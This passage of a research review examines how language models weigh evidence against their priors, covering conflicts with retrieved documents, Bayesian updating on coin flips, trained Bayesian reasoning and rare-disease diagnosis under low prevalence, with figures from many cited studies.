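Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a more elaborate instruction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write down its own answer and the document's, compare them, find the statement that caused any conflict, and then decide on an answer. This raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% on 2,250 questions with corrupted documents, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% with the original documents.

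The procedure therefore made the model more sceptical without improving its overall judgement. With these figures, it helps overall only if more than 54% of documents are corrupt, so it could be worthwhile under attack. In a deliberately extreme test, in which every document asserted a popular misconception, it raised accuracy from 15.0% to 62.0%. But an ordinary search should return far fewer bad documents.

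In some models, the written steps may not drive the decision. Chen and colleagues inserted a line into the reasoning stating that the model fully trusted the document and saw no conflict. Gemini's accuracy on corrupted documents dropped from 78.1% to 28.0%, but accuracy in three Claude models hardly changed, even though the procedure had raised it by 2 to 5 points.

Adding more documents had mixed results. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each ClashEval question, GPT-4o got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It followed wrong answers 38% of the time instead of 58%, and right answers 87% of the time instead of 90%. Claude Opus got worse, because it followed wrong answers only slightly less often (24% instead of 29%) but its rate for right answers fell from 90% to 78%.

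### Comparing answers with and without the document

Software can also change the balance when the model generates its answer. *Context-aware decoding*, a method from Shi and colleagues that Chen and colleagues discuss, compares the probabilities of each possible next token with and without the document, then exaggerates the difference. For a one-token answer a, the score is

score(a) = (1 + α) × log p(a | c, q) − α × log p(a | q)

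where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. Suppose that, after reading the document, the model's log odds for the document's answer against its own equal w × (prior log odds) + e, where w is the prior weight and e is the document's contribution. Context-aware decoding turns them into

[(1 + α)w − α] × (prior log odds) + (1 + α) × e

If w is one, context-aware decoding keeps the prior at full weight but counts the document 1 + α times. If w is 0.4, which is within the range that Kawada and Kellis measured, and α is 0.5, it reduces the prior's weight to 0.1 and counts the document 1.5 times. With the earlier prior odds of 1 to 990 and factor of 81, context-aware decoding would turn the model's odds of 5 to 1 into about 365 to 1, although the correct odds are about 1 to 12.

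The formula applies equally to true and false documents, so it makes the model defer more to both. Chen and colleagues point out that this can be wrong when the document is false. A negative α would move the prior weight back toward one, but it would also weaken the evidence. The prior weight reaches one only at α = −1, where the document has no effect.

Wu and colleagues have the model generate one answer with the document and one without, then keep the answer with the higher average token probability. Because answers given with a document nearly all have high probabilities, a refined version instead compares each answer's percentile among answers of the same kind, with or without a document.

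With the refined version, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It followed about 21% of wrong documents, down from 61%, but it also kept its own wrong answer when given 17% of right documents, up from 4%. Randomly switching to the unaided answer often enough to cause the same number of errors on right documents gave an accuracy of only 57.5%, so the method does improve the model's ability to tell right documents from wrong ones.

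The method can still lower accuracy when most documents are right. Half of the test cases had a wrong document. The figures imply that the method helps only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of the conflicts where either the model or the document is right. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without help. If only 5% of documents were wrong, and their errors were unrelated to the model's, the document would be wrong in fewer than 5% of such conflicts. The method would then need a higher threshold for overriding documents.

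### Training on conflicts

Longpre and colleagues also added documents with swapped names to the training data and made the swapped-in name the correct answer. This made the model's use of memorised answers negligible. The model's score on questions from a different source, measured by overlap with the correct answer, also rose by 4% to 7%.

This training makes the model defer more to good and bad documents alike. The target was always the document's answer, so the model was never trained to reject one. Its score on new questions improved because the documents in that test were correct. *Knowledgeable-R1*, which Jeripity Venkata cites, instead uses reinforcement learning to train the choice between memory and context. Teaching a model that choice requires training data with both false documents, where the memorised answer is correct, and true documents that correct the model's mistakes.

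## Whether language models give evidence the weight its amount deserves

When a model reads a document, it is usually a matter of judgement how far its answer should move. Coin flips allow an exact calculation. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and every chance is equally plausible beforehand. An observer who has seen k heads in n tosses should then expect heads on the next toss with probability

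(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The observer should hold this prediction more firmly the more tosses it is based on. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%, but if the next 16 tosses produce 12 heads, the first prediction should rise to 14/20, or 70%, and the second only to 33/58, or 57%. A belief formed from n tosses should count as much as n new tosses, and n is called its effective sample size. A model can therefore give the right probability now and still change it by the wrong amount when it reads new evidence.

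### Poor starting points and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, first measured the learned priors of small open models. They used 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read off the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model favoured heads, and stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely helped. Models without instruction tuning generally kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mostly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%.

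Actual flips had much more effect. As few as three in the prompt clearly improved the predictions, and more flips brought them closer to the true rate, though some error remained even with 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of the remaining error comes from the poor priors.

Their own data suggest a larger problem with how much weight the models give the flips. In one test they wrote out 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the rest from one with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' predictions well. The predictions were closer to a rule that multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. A γ of one gives ordinary updating, and a lower γ makes older flips count for less. The fitted values for eight models ran from 0.31 to 0.91.

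Under this rule, a long run of flips counts as at most 1/(1 − γ) flips, the sum of 1 + γ + γ² + …. That is about 11 flips for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had the highest γ, and 1.4 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had the lowest. Discounting old flips makes sense if the coin may have changed, as it had in this test, but one or two flips are too few to estimate the bias of almost any coin.

### Measuring what a belief is worth

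In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds a belief by converting it into a number of tosses. They give the model some evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses are heads, then add m new tosses in which the proportion is κ. After repeating this with different proportions, they fit the line

p = c + a × π + S × κ

Here p is the model's final probability of heads and c is a constant. The slope a is how strongly the answer still follows the old proportion, and S is how strongly it follows the new one. The weight of the old belief is

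w = m × a / S

The ratio a/S compares the influence of the old evidence with that of the m new tosses, and multiplying it by m converts it to a number of tosses.

For a Bayesian observer with a flat prior, the final probability is (1 + nπ + mκ)/(n + m + 2). The slopes are a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w equals n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.20 and w is 64. A model with a = 0.55 and S = 0.35 would have a w of 25, so it would be treating the 64 old tosses as if they were 25.

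Because w is a ratio, some irrelevant habits of a model don't affect it. For example, a model that pulls every answer halfway toward 50% halves both slopes, which leaves w unchanged. The correct value of w is the number of tosses behind the belief, whereas the prior weight used earlier should equal one.

### Sixty-four tosses in nine models

Li and colleagues presented 64 coin tosses either as a written record of every outcome or as a count of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin, so w should be 64 either way. The models answered without a reasoning step. One version of the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and the other asked for the percentage chance of heads on the next toss. A Bayesian observer would give the same number to both. The table shows the weights for six of the nine models.

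| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models weighted the 64 tosses as if there were 20 to 53 of them when given a record, and 9 to 151 when given a summary. Larger models did no better, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest (122 to 397 billion parameters) and 2.1 in the models with up to 32 billion. Because some weights were too high and others too low, no single correction would fix them.

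In the three smallest models, raising the number of tosses stated in a summary from 8 to 64 multiplied the weight by only 0.7 to 3.5, when it should have multiplied it by eight. Some of the averages also combine very different answers. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary and then new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses repeated the old proportion, so its weight of 100 is an average of those answers and others that used the new tosses.

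Li and colleagues ran a simpler test that doesn't need the formula. They picked records and summaries that led a model to almost the same estimate, within two percentage points, and then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record, but in Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. So when a system replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space, the summary may preserve the model's current answer but change how it reacts to later evidence.

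The type of question also helps explain why coin flips outweighed a stated bias in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, who measured the probability of the next word. Llama-3.1-8B used each kind of evidence for only one kind of answer. When it continued a sequence, its probability of heads as the next word followed a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74 and a stated rate with a slope of 0.01. When the prompt asked for the expected number of heads, the slopes were 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated rate.

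Even the layout of the text changed how much new tosses affected the model. When sixteen new tosses were on a separate line, Llama-3.1-8B's next-toss probability responded to them with a slope of 0.36, but the correct slope was 0.20. When the new tosses were on the same line as the old record, they had no effect.

Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the answer again from the text each time, rather than storing a count of the evidence behind a belief. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes while the model processed the text after the record. The weight the model gave the record fell to 29% of its earlier value, although the model had processed the last 16 outcomes with the first 48 visible.

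They also directly changed some models' internal activity, which produced the same prediction as a record would, but with no text to support it. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased most of the change, while an unrelated passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, the change lasted about as well as a belief based on a real record, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

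### Writing out the counts

When models reasoned before answering, they gave the evidence close to the correct weight. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether they saw them as a record or a summary. In nearly all cases, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

The models had the most trouble with counting. Their answers matched the true counts in 64% to 79% of cases after a 64-toss record, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted and the mistake changed the result, its answer followed the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. Qwen3.5-122B typically wrote about 11,000 tokens of reasoning for a 64-toss record.

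Some leading commercial models do well on this task. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, weighted both a record and a summary at 66. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon weighted both at 58 to 64, while GPT-6 Sol weighted a record at 67 to 72 but a summary at only 39 to 49.

Reasoning did not produce the same agreement when the old evidence was a statement instead of a set of tosses. In these trials, a source reported the chance of heads, and the prompt gave the source's past accuracy. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time puts the chance at 25%, and 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads. If a mistaken report carries no information about the coin, the right prior is a robust mixture, with 95% of the weight on a rate of exactly 25% and 5% on a flat prior. The new tosses reduce the weight on 25% to about 1%, and the estimate should be 72%.

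The three models often used other rules. In 47% of its answers, Qwen3.5-122B averaged the stated rate and the observed rate, using the source's accuracy as a fixed weight. In the example, that gives 0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 75%, or about 28%. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used the tosses alone, which gives roughly the right answer here but discards useful information when there are few tosses. In 46% of its answers, Qwen3-32B updated the probability that the source was right, its most common rule. A model can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the answer wrong if it misjudges what the source's statement is evidence of.

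### Calculating a posterior on request

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests models on problems where the prompt determines how much weight the evidence deserves. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins and gave the models a prior over the classes, the distribution of each measurable attribute within each class, and some test results, then asked for the posterior.

In one example, four classes started out equally likely, and the model received one reading. The correct posterior was 96.7% for one class and 3.3% for another. Answering directly, Gemma-4-31B gave the same two classes 64.3% and 35.7%. It identified the more likely class, but gave it odds of 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. With reasoning switched on, it calculated the likelihoods step by step and got the exact answer.

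Because of these errors, models that chose their own tests and answered without reasoning gave the true class a final probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program's. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the program throughout. Most of the remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or cases where the model ran out of space. Models also tended to keep checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

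A harder version had likelihoods with no exact formula, so the usual method is simulation. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one such problem under three conditions:

| Protein class | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
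| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

With reasoning only, the model correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two classes that should have received 42% between them. Zeros are especially harmful because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, however strong the later evidence. When the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about one percentage point of the reference answer for every class. It was the only model tested with code and is no longer among the strongest, so this result probably understates what current models can do.

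A second test used Twenty Questions, where the model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. Such answers have no external likelihood, so Filbry and colleagues used the model's own. They asked the model how probable each answer would be for each animal, multiplied those probabilities, and compared the result with the posterior the model gave. Without reasoning, the two soon diverged. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This shows that a model can combine its own judgements correctly, though the judgements themselves may be wrong.

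### Weighing evidence when nobody asks for a calculation

Calculating a posterior on request is a different ability from giving evidence the right weight in an ordinary answer. The protein problems test the first ability by supplying a prior and a likelihood and asking for a posterior, which recent models with reasoning and code calculate very well. A person who shares a news article or test results supplies neither, so the model has to recognise that the evidence should change its answer, judge how strong it is, and use that judgement. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap with logic puzzles, where models adopted solutions that they rejected when asked to check them.

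*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use what they infer. It gave seven models (3 to 70 billion parameters) a new user's ratings of 50 films, one at a time, along with the average ratings from four types of user. The models had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Each task was scored by the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the Bayesian one, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match.

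From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance from the Bayesian standard fell from 61% to 45% for the user's type but rose from 28% to 53% for the predicted rating. The Bayesian standard had an advantage, since it used the full distribution of ratings for each type while the models saw only averages. But it had this advantage over every model, so that doesn't explain why the largest was better at identifying the type and worse at predicting the rating. In some cases, a model did better when told which type it had judged most likely, which suggests that it hadn't fully used that inference before.

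The same study gave models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next flip after each. Smaller models' probabilities stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' often moved too far toward 0% or 100% when the Bayesian estimate was still moderate. Some of this overshooting may come from asking for a prediction. The best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a model that gives "heads" a probability near 100% may be choosing the best guess instead of reporting how likely heads is.

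Presenting evidence in a conversation also changed how models used it. In a medical test, Samanta and colleagues gave models the same symptoms either as plain text or in a dialogue with a simulated patient who described them accurately. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower in the dialogue than in plain text. The two largest showed no clear difference.

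### Why a belief can shift suddenly

A model may seem to ignore a series of examples and then change its answer after a few more. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied this with up to 128 examples in the prompt. In most of their tests, the examples were yes-or-no answers that fitted one personality, such as that of someone who believes life has no meaning. As the number of examples grew, the probability that the model would answer the same way rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

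Bayes' rule also predicts an S-shape, because steady increases in the log odds do not raise the probability steadily. Suppose the log odds start at −5, a probability of 0.7%, and each example adds 0.5. The probability is 12% after six examples, 50% after ten and 88% after fourteen. Most of the rise happens between the sixth and fourteenth examples, even though every example is equally strong. Someone who stopped after five might wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring the examples.

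The departure from the simple calculation is in how the evidence adds up. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula

log posterior odds = b + g × N^(1 − α)

where b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples, g sets their strength and α sets how quickly later examples lose force. If α is zero, every example counts equally. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence. With the invented figures above, a model would then need 100 examples to reach 50% instead of ten. The fitted formula predicted the models' average behaviour closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on data held out from the fit.

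A declining effect isn't necessarily an error, because later examples should count for less if they partly repeat earlier ones, just as several reports from one source should. The personality tests have no exact standard for how much less they should count. But the similar decline that Kawada and Kellis found in arithmetic was too steep for independent messages.

### Training models on Bayesian answers

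One way to improve how a model weighs evidence unprompted is to train it on the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Qiu and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task, and *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which the user prefers. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

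In tests, Gemma-2 9B agreed with a Bayesian program's recommendations 84% of the time after training on those recommendations, and 69% after training on users' true choices. Before either training, its agreement was close to the one-third expected by chance. The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong because it doesn't know the user's preferences. Training on them probably worked better because they depend only on the evidence so far. The user's true choice also depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn to derive it from that evidence.

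The first version also reflected uncertainty better. The spread of its probabilities had a correlation of 0.61 with the spread of the Bayesian program's, compared with 0.30 for the version trained on true choices. When it recommended the wrong flight, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice. The other version's averages were 48% and 26%.

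Tsvilodub and colleagues then estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. Putting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the explicit formula for choosing a flight gave recommendations about as accurate as the model's own, so its remaining errors seem to come mainly from imperfect beliefs rather than from how it turns beliefs into choices. The internal activity of the version trained on true choices contained more information about the user than that version used. Giving it the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs improved its recommendations, but they were still less accurate than the Bayesian-trained model's.

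Even the better version disagreed with the Bayesian program in about one case in six, and both were more decisive than the program. The task always presents evidence in the same form, with four known features and a clear choice in every round, so success on it doesn't show that a model would properly weigh a news article or a user's correction.

Agreement on recommendations also doesn't show that a belief has the right weight. Two models could recommend the same flight after five rounds and react very differently to a sixth. To help test this, Li and colleagues suggest training one model on examples that resemble evidence and another directly on the target probability until both make the same prediction, then comparing how quickly each revises it when new evidence conflicts with it.

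## Diagnosing rare diseases when prevalence and findings point apart

In diagnosis, the prior is a disease's *prevalence*, the share of a population that has it. The evidence is the patient's findings, meaning symptoms, signs and test results. When a patient has a rare disease, the prior odds are heavily against the correct diagnosis.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 20,000, and a rash is 100 times more common in people with the disease than in people without it. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 19,999. For a patient with the rash, the odds rise to 100 to 19,999, a probability of about 0.5%.

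Counting people gives the same answer. Say the rash appears in 80% of people with the disease and 0.8% of everyone else. In a population of a million, 50 people have the disease and 40 of them have the rash, but so do about 8,000 people without the disease. A doctor who diagnosed the disease in everyone with the rash would be wrong about 200 times for each time they were right.

In a specialist clinic, 1 patient in 200 might have the disease. The same rash then gives odds of 100 to 199, a probability of about 33%. Out of 10,000 patients, 40 have both the disease and the rash, and about 80 have the rash without the disease.

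Low prevalence is therefore a sound reason for doubt, and it matters for more common diseases too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where 1% of the women have cancer. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, a woman with a positive result has only about a 7% chance of having cancer. But even a 0.5% chance of disease can justify a cheap blood test if the disease is dangerous and treatable.

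A model can err by using the wrong population's prevalence. If it applied the general population's figure in the specialist clinic, it would put the probability at 0.5% instead of 33%, and a public symptom checker that used the clinic's figure would overestimate the probability. A model can also err by letting prevalence override decisive findings. If a genetic test result is a million times more likely with the disease than without it, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of the disease, even in the general population.

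The disease is more prevalent at the clinic because other doctors refer patients with suspicious findings. If they refer patients because of this rash, most of the clinic's patients will have it, and seeing the rash adds little evidence. Using both the clinic's prevalence and the full factor of 100 would then count the rash twice.

### Prevalence in patients and frequency in text

A language model learns about diseases from text, which doesn't mention them in proportion to how common they are. Doctors publish reports about unusual patients but seldom about ordinary cases of flu. The subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* is "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", meaning that a model's probability of naming a disease can differ from a patient's probability of having it before any tests.

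For example, disease A might be five times as common as disease B, while medical text mentions B ten times as often. The correct prior odds are 5 to 1 in favour of A, but a model that learned its prior from mentions would start at 10 to 1 in favour of B. Its odds would be wrong by a factor of 50, so it would need a finding 50 times as likely under A as under B just to reach the correct prior. This error can make a model suggest a famous rare disease too often and an obscure one not often enough.

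It is hard to show how much of this happens in practice, because diseases that are rare in patients are often rare in text as well. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that models did much worse on ultra-rare diseases, those with fewer than ten cases per million people. They also describe a different result from RareArena, another rare-disease test, where accuracy rose with the number of mentions in the medical literature and did not fall as diseases became rarer. To control roughly for how well known each disease was, Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with the same number of published cases in their collection. The average gap in accuracy between less rare and ultra-rare diseases shrank only from 15.9 to 15.1 percentage points. But the number of published cases is a crude substitute for how often a disease appeared in a model's training text, which they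 couldn't measure.

Models may also not know how likely each finding is in a given disease. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) asked six models for the typical findings and genes of 10,892 rare diseases, and they generally recalled few of those listed in expert databases. Yet older diagnostic software ranked diseases almost as well with the models' lists of findings as with the experts' lists, which suggests the models knew more than their exact matches with the databases showed.

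Counts from text can still help with diagnosis. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) matched a language model's accuracy on medical exam questions using simple counts of how often findings and diagnoses appear together, although the language models seemed to use a different mechanism.

An obvious remedy for a bad prior is to state the right one in the prompt. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested something similar with intensive-care records. With the current evidence fixed, raising the prior risk from 10% to 90% raised the models' estimates by 26.2 percentage points. The size of this shift doesn't show whether the models relied on the prior too much or too little, because the correct shift depends on the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, it would be 80 points if the current evidence were neutral, about 26 if the evidence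 favoured one outcome by a factor of about 25, and zero if the current record already contained all the information behind the earlier estimate. A clearer fault is that the models responded more to signs of worsening breathing than to matched signs of improvement.

### Findings that rule out the common disease

*Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* (2026) introduces DiagRare, a test in which the findings are meant to settle the diagnosis regardless of prevalence. Its 696 short case descriptions cover 58 diseases and state which findings are present and which are absent. First-choice accuracy ranged from 31.6% to 100% across five models.

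The weakest model made 476 errors, and in 278 of them it gave the same common diagnosis, although those patients had 45 different diseases. Its answers had an entropy of 3.33 bits, equivalent to using about ten diagnoses equally often, whereas using all 58 equally often would give 5.86 bits. Another model answered every case correctly from the same findings, so the evidence was decisive and the weakest model's prior clearly overrode it.

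Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a milder version of the error. On rare diseases, it included the right diagnosis in its top three 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3%. Its accuracy rose from 84.5% to 97.0% as the descriptions listed more negative findings, but fell as they listed more positive ones.

Bayes' rule explains why findings that rule something out can be so useful. Suppose a common disease affects 1 person in 100 and causes a certain set of symptoms in 5% of its patients, while a rare disease affects 1 in 20,000 and causes those symptoms in 90%. In a million people, 500 have the symptoms because of the common disease and 45 because of the rare one, so the common disease is about 11 times as likely. Suppose also that a test is positive in 99% of patients with the common disease and never in patients with the rare one. If the test comes back negative, only 5 of the 500 patients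 with the common disease remain, along with all 45 with the rare one, so the rare disease is now nine times as likely. A symptom that both diseases cause equally often would not have changed the odds.

This doesn't explain why positive findings made Claude less accurate. Extra evidence should not lower the average accuracy of someone who weighs it correctly. Claude may have treated findings shared by several diseases as support for the most common one, or the cases with more positive findings may have been harder.

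### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, do the calculation outside the language model. Their system, MoBayes, uses the language model only to turn a simulated patient's replies into coded findings and to phrase the next question. A separate program holds a table with the prevalence of 49 diseases and the probability of each of 314 findings under each disease. After every reply, it applies Bayes' rule and picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. After at least 12 questions, it gives a diagnosis as soon as one disease's probability passes a set threshold. If no disease does so before the questions run out, it gives no diagnosis.

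The table compares MoBayes, which uses the small model GPT-5.4-nano for language, with the larger GPT-5.4 alone. "Rare" here means the 16 least common of the 49 diseases.

| Diseases | Patients | MoBayes | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 90% | 55% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| Rare | 13 | 69% | 54% |
| All | 50 | 78% | 60% |

The lead on rare diseases is only two patients, with nine correct diagnoses against seven. Kesmen and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's weakness on rare diseases to how often diseases appear in its training text. But a bias toward common diseases would have made it do better on those, and it did no better.

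MoBayes also had better information, because its table came from about a million simulated records of the same kind as the test patients. Kesmen and colleagues therefore ran another comparison in which GPT-5.4 supplied the probabilities for the table and, separately, those for generating the patients. MoBayes then got 70% right and GPT-5.4 alone got 72%, so much of the earlier lead probably came from better probabilities. The separation still helped the small model, which got only 52% right by itself.

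This second comparison did show the pattern that a text-frequency bias would produce. On a score that combines accuracy with the share of patients diagnosed, GPT-5.4 fell from 95 on common diseases to 75 on rare ones, while MoBayes scored 83 and 84. However, the simulation drew each patient's findings independently, as MoBayes assumes, whereas real symptoms often occur together.

Another experiment replaced the real prevalences with equal ones. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%, but it rose from 62% to 77% on rare diseases and fell from 76% to 65% on medium ones. Equal prevalences should help rare diseases and hurt others, but each change again amounts to only two patients. With the real prevalences, the same system scored 78% in the main run and 70% in this one, so chance could explain both changes.

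The strongest argument for MoBayes is that a hospital can replace the prevalence table with its own figures without retraining a language model, which addresses the problem of using figures from the wrong population. However, the program cannot diagnose a disease that is missing from its table.

### Published cases and hospital records

Older diagnostic software also keeps its medical knowledge in an explicit database. Exomiser, which many genetics laboratories use, compares a patient's findings with expert-written disease profiles. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Each system received the same standardised findings, about 16 per patient, and no genetic data. Exomiser ranked the correct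 disease first in 35.5% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked it first in 23.6% and in its top ten in 36.8%.

The result no longer describes the best language models, since o1-preview dates from September 2024. The comparison may also have favoured the older software. Several of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser. Experts may also have written some disease profiles from the same publications that supplied the test cases. Jiang and colleagues found this overlap in 61% of ultra-rare cases. When they removed information that came only from the publication describing the patient, the accuracy of their own program for matching findings to profiles fell from 49% to 26% on those cases.

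Newer comparisons favour language models, especially on full medical records. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and Exomiser on 283 hospital records and on RareBench, a collection of cases with curated findings. Jiang and colleagues used a later version of the collection that the 5,213 cases came from. The table shows how often each system ranked the right diagnosis first.

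| Test | Input | Language model | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | Curated findings | 23.6% (o1-preview) | 35.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, ultra-rare diseases | Curated findings | 18.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 13.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, RareBench | Curated findings | 35.3% (GPT-5) | 23.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, hospital records | Full text | 57.8% (GPT-5) | 4.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, Jiang and colleagues scored Exomiser on the genes it ranked, and Reese and colleagues accepted a broader disease family as correct. But the last row shows how much the input matters. Exomiser can't read a medical record, so other software first had to extract standardised findings, which lost much of the evidence. The full text also includes scans, treatments and sometimes genetic results, some of which may nearly reveal the diagnosis.

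Hospital notes are not always easier for language models. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 1,000 hospital patients and confirmed a rare disease in 145 of them. They extracted an average of 128 findings per patient and asked five open models for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first about 20% of the time and in the top ten about 40%.

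Many of the 128 findings presumably came from the patients' other illnesses. Such findings have a likelihood ratio near one and should barely change the odds, but a model has to recognise them. The models also received only the list of findings, not the notes, and all five are well behind the strongest models of 2026.

### When a system should hold back a diagnosis

A system that is often wrong can still be useful if it endorses a diagnosis only when it is likely to be right. How far this can help depends on how many correct answers it has to begin with. Suppose a model's first choice is right for a share p of patients, and the system endorses it for a share c. Even if it picked out every correct answer, its accuracy on the endorsed cases could be no higher than

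p / c, or 100% if that is smaller

Jiang and colleagues tested eight open models, small enough for a hospital to run itself, on 2,000 patient records. On ultra-rare diseases, the best of them was right 4.6% of the time, or for 46 patients in 1,000. If the system endorses only the 100 diagnoses it is most confident in, at most 46 can be right, however well it judges its own uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 18.6% of the time without reasoning and 22.4% with it, so all 100 endorsed diagnoses could be right, though that isn't guaranteed.

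The system also needs a good signal of confidence. Exomiser's top-ranked disease was correct for 13.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Accuracy was 29.0% among the 10% of patients with the largest gap between the top two scores. The top score alone was not a useful signal, because accuracy was at most 4.3% among the 10% of patients with the highest top scores. A long list of findings can raise every candidate's score, but subtracting the second score from the first removes any increase they share. If the scores are log probabilities, the gap is the log odds between the two leading diseases.

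Raising MoBayes's threshold for giving a diagnosis makes it diagnose fewer patients, but more accurately. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handling the language, MoBayes diagnosed 86% of patients at a threshold of 50%, and 79% of those diagnoses were correct. At a threshold of 95%, it diagnosed 58% of patients, and 97% of those diagnoses were correct. These patients were simulated and had one of only 49 diseases, so real cases would be harder.

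Withholding a model's output can also do harm. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when this happened than when they had no model, because they took the lack of output to mean that nothing was wrong. Their own proposed system would therefore always show the doctor the list of possible diseases and at most withhold the mark of confidence. But none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings received that mark, so new patients and those without access to specialists would be the least likely to benefit.

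### Counting false alarms among ordinary patients

Every patient in the published-case collections and in MIMIC-RD has a rare disease. Testing on them rewards a model for ignoring prevalence, because the model never has to recognise a patient without a rare disease. In the example of the rash, the rule "diagnose the disease whenever the rash appears" would score 80% on a test of only patients with the disease. Among the general public, the same rule would produce 200 false alarms for every correct diagnosis. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) warns that its own program for suggesting rare diseases would probably suggest them too often if used alone. The paper therefore has a general language model weigh the program's suggestions against common diseases.

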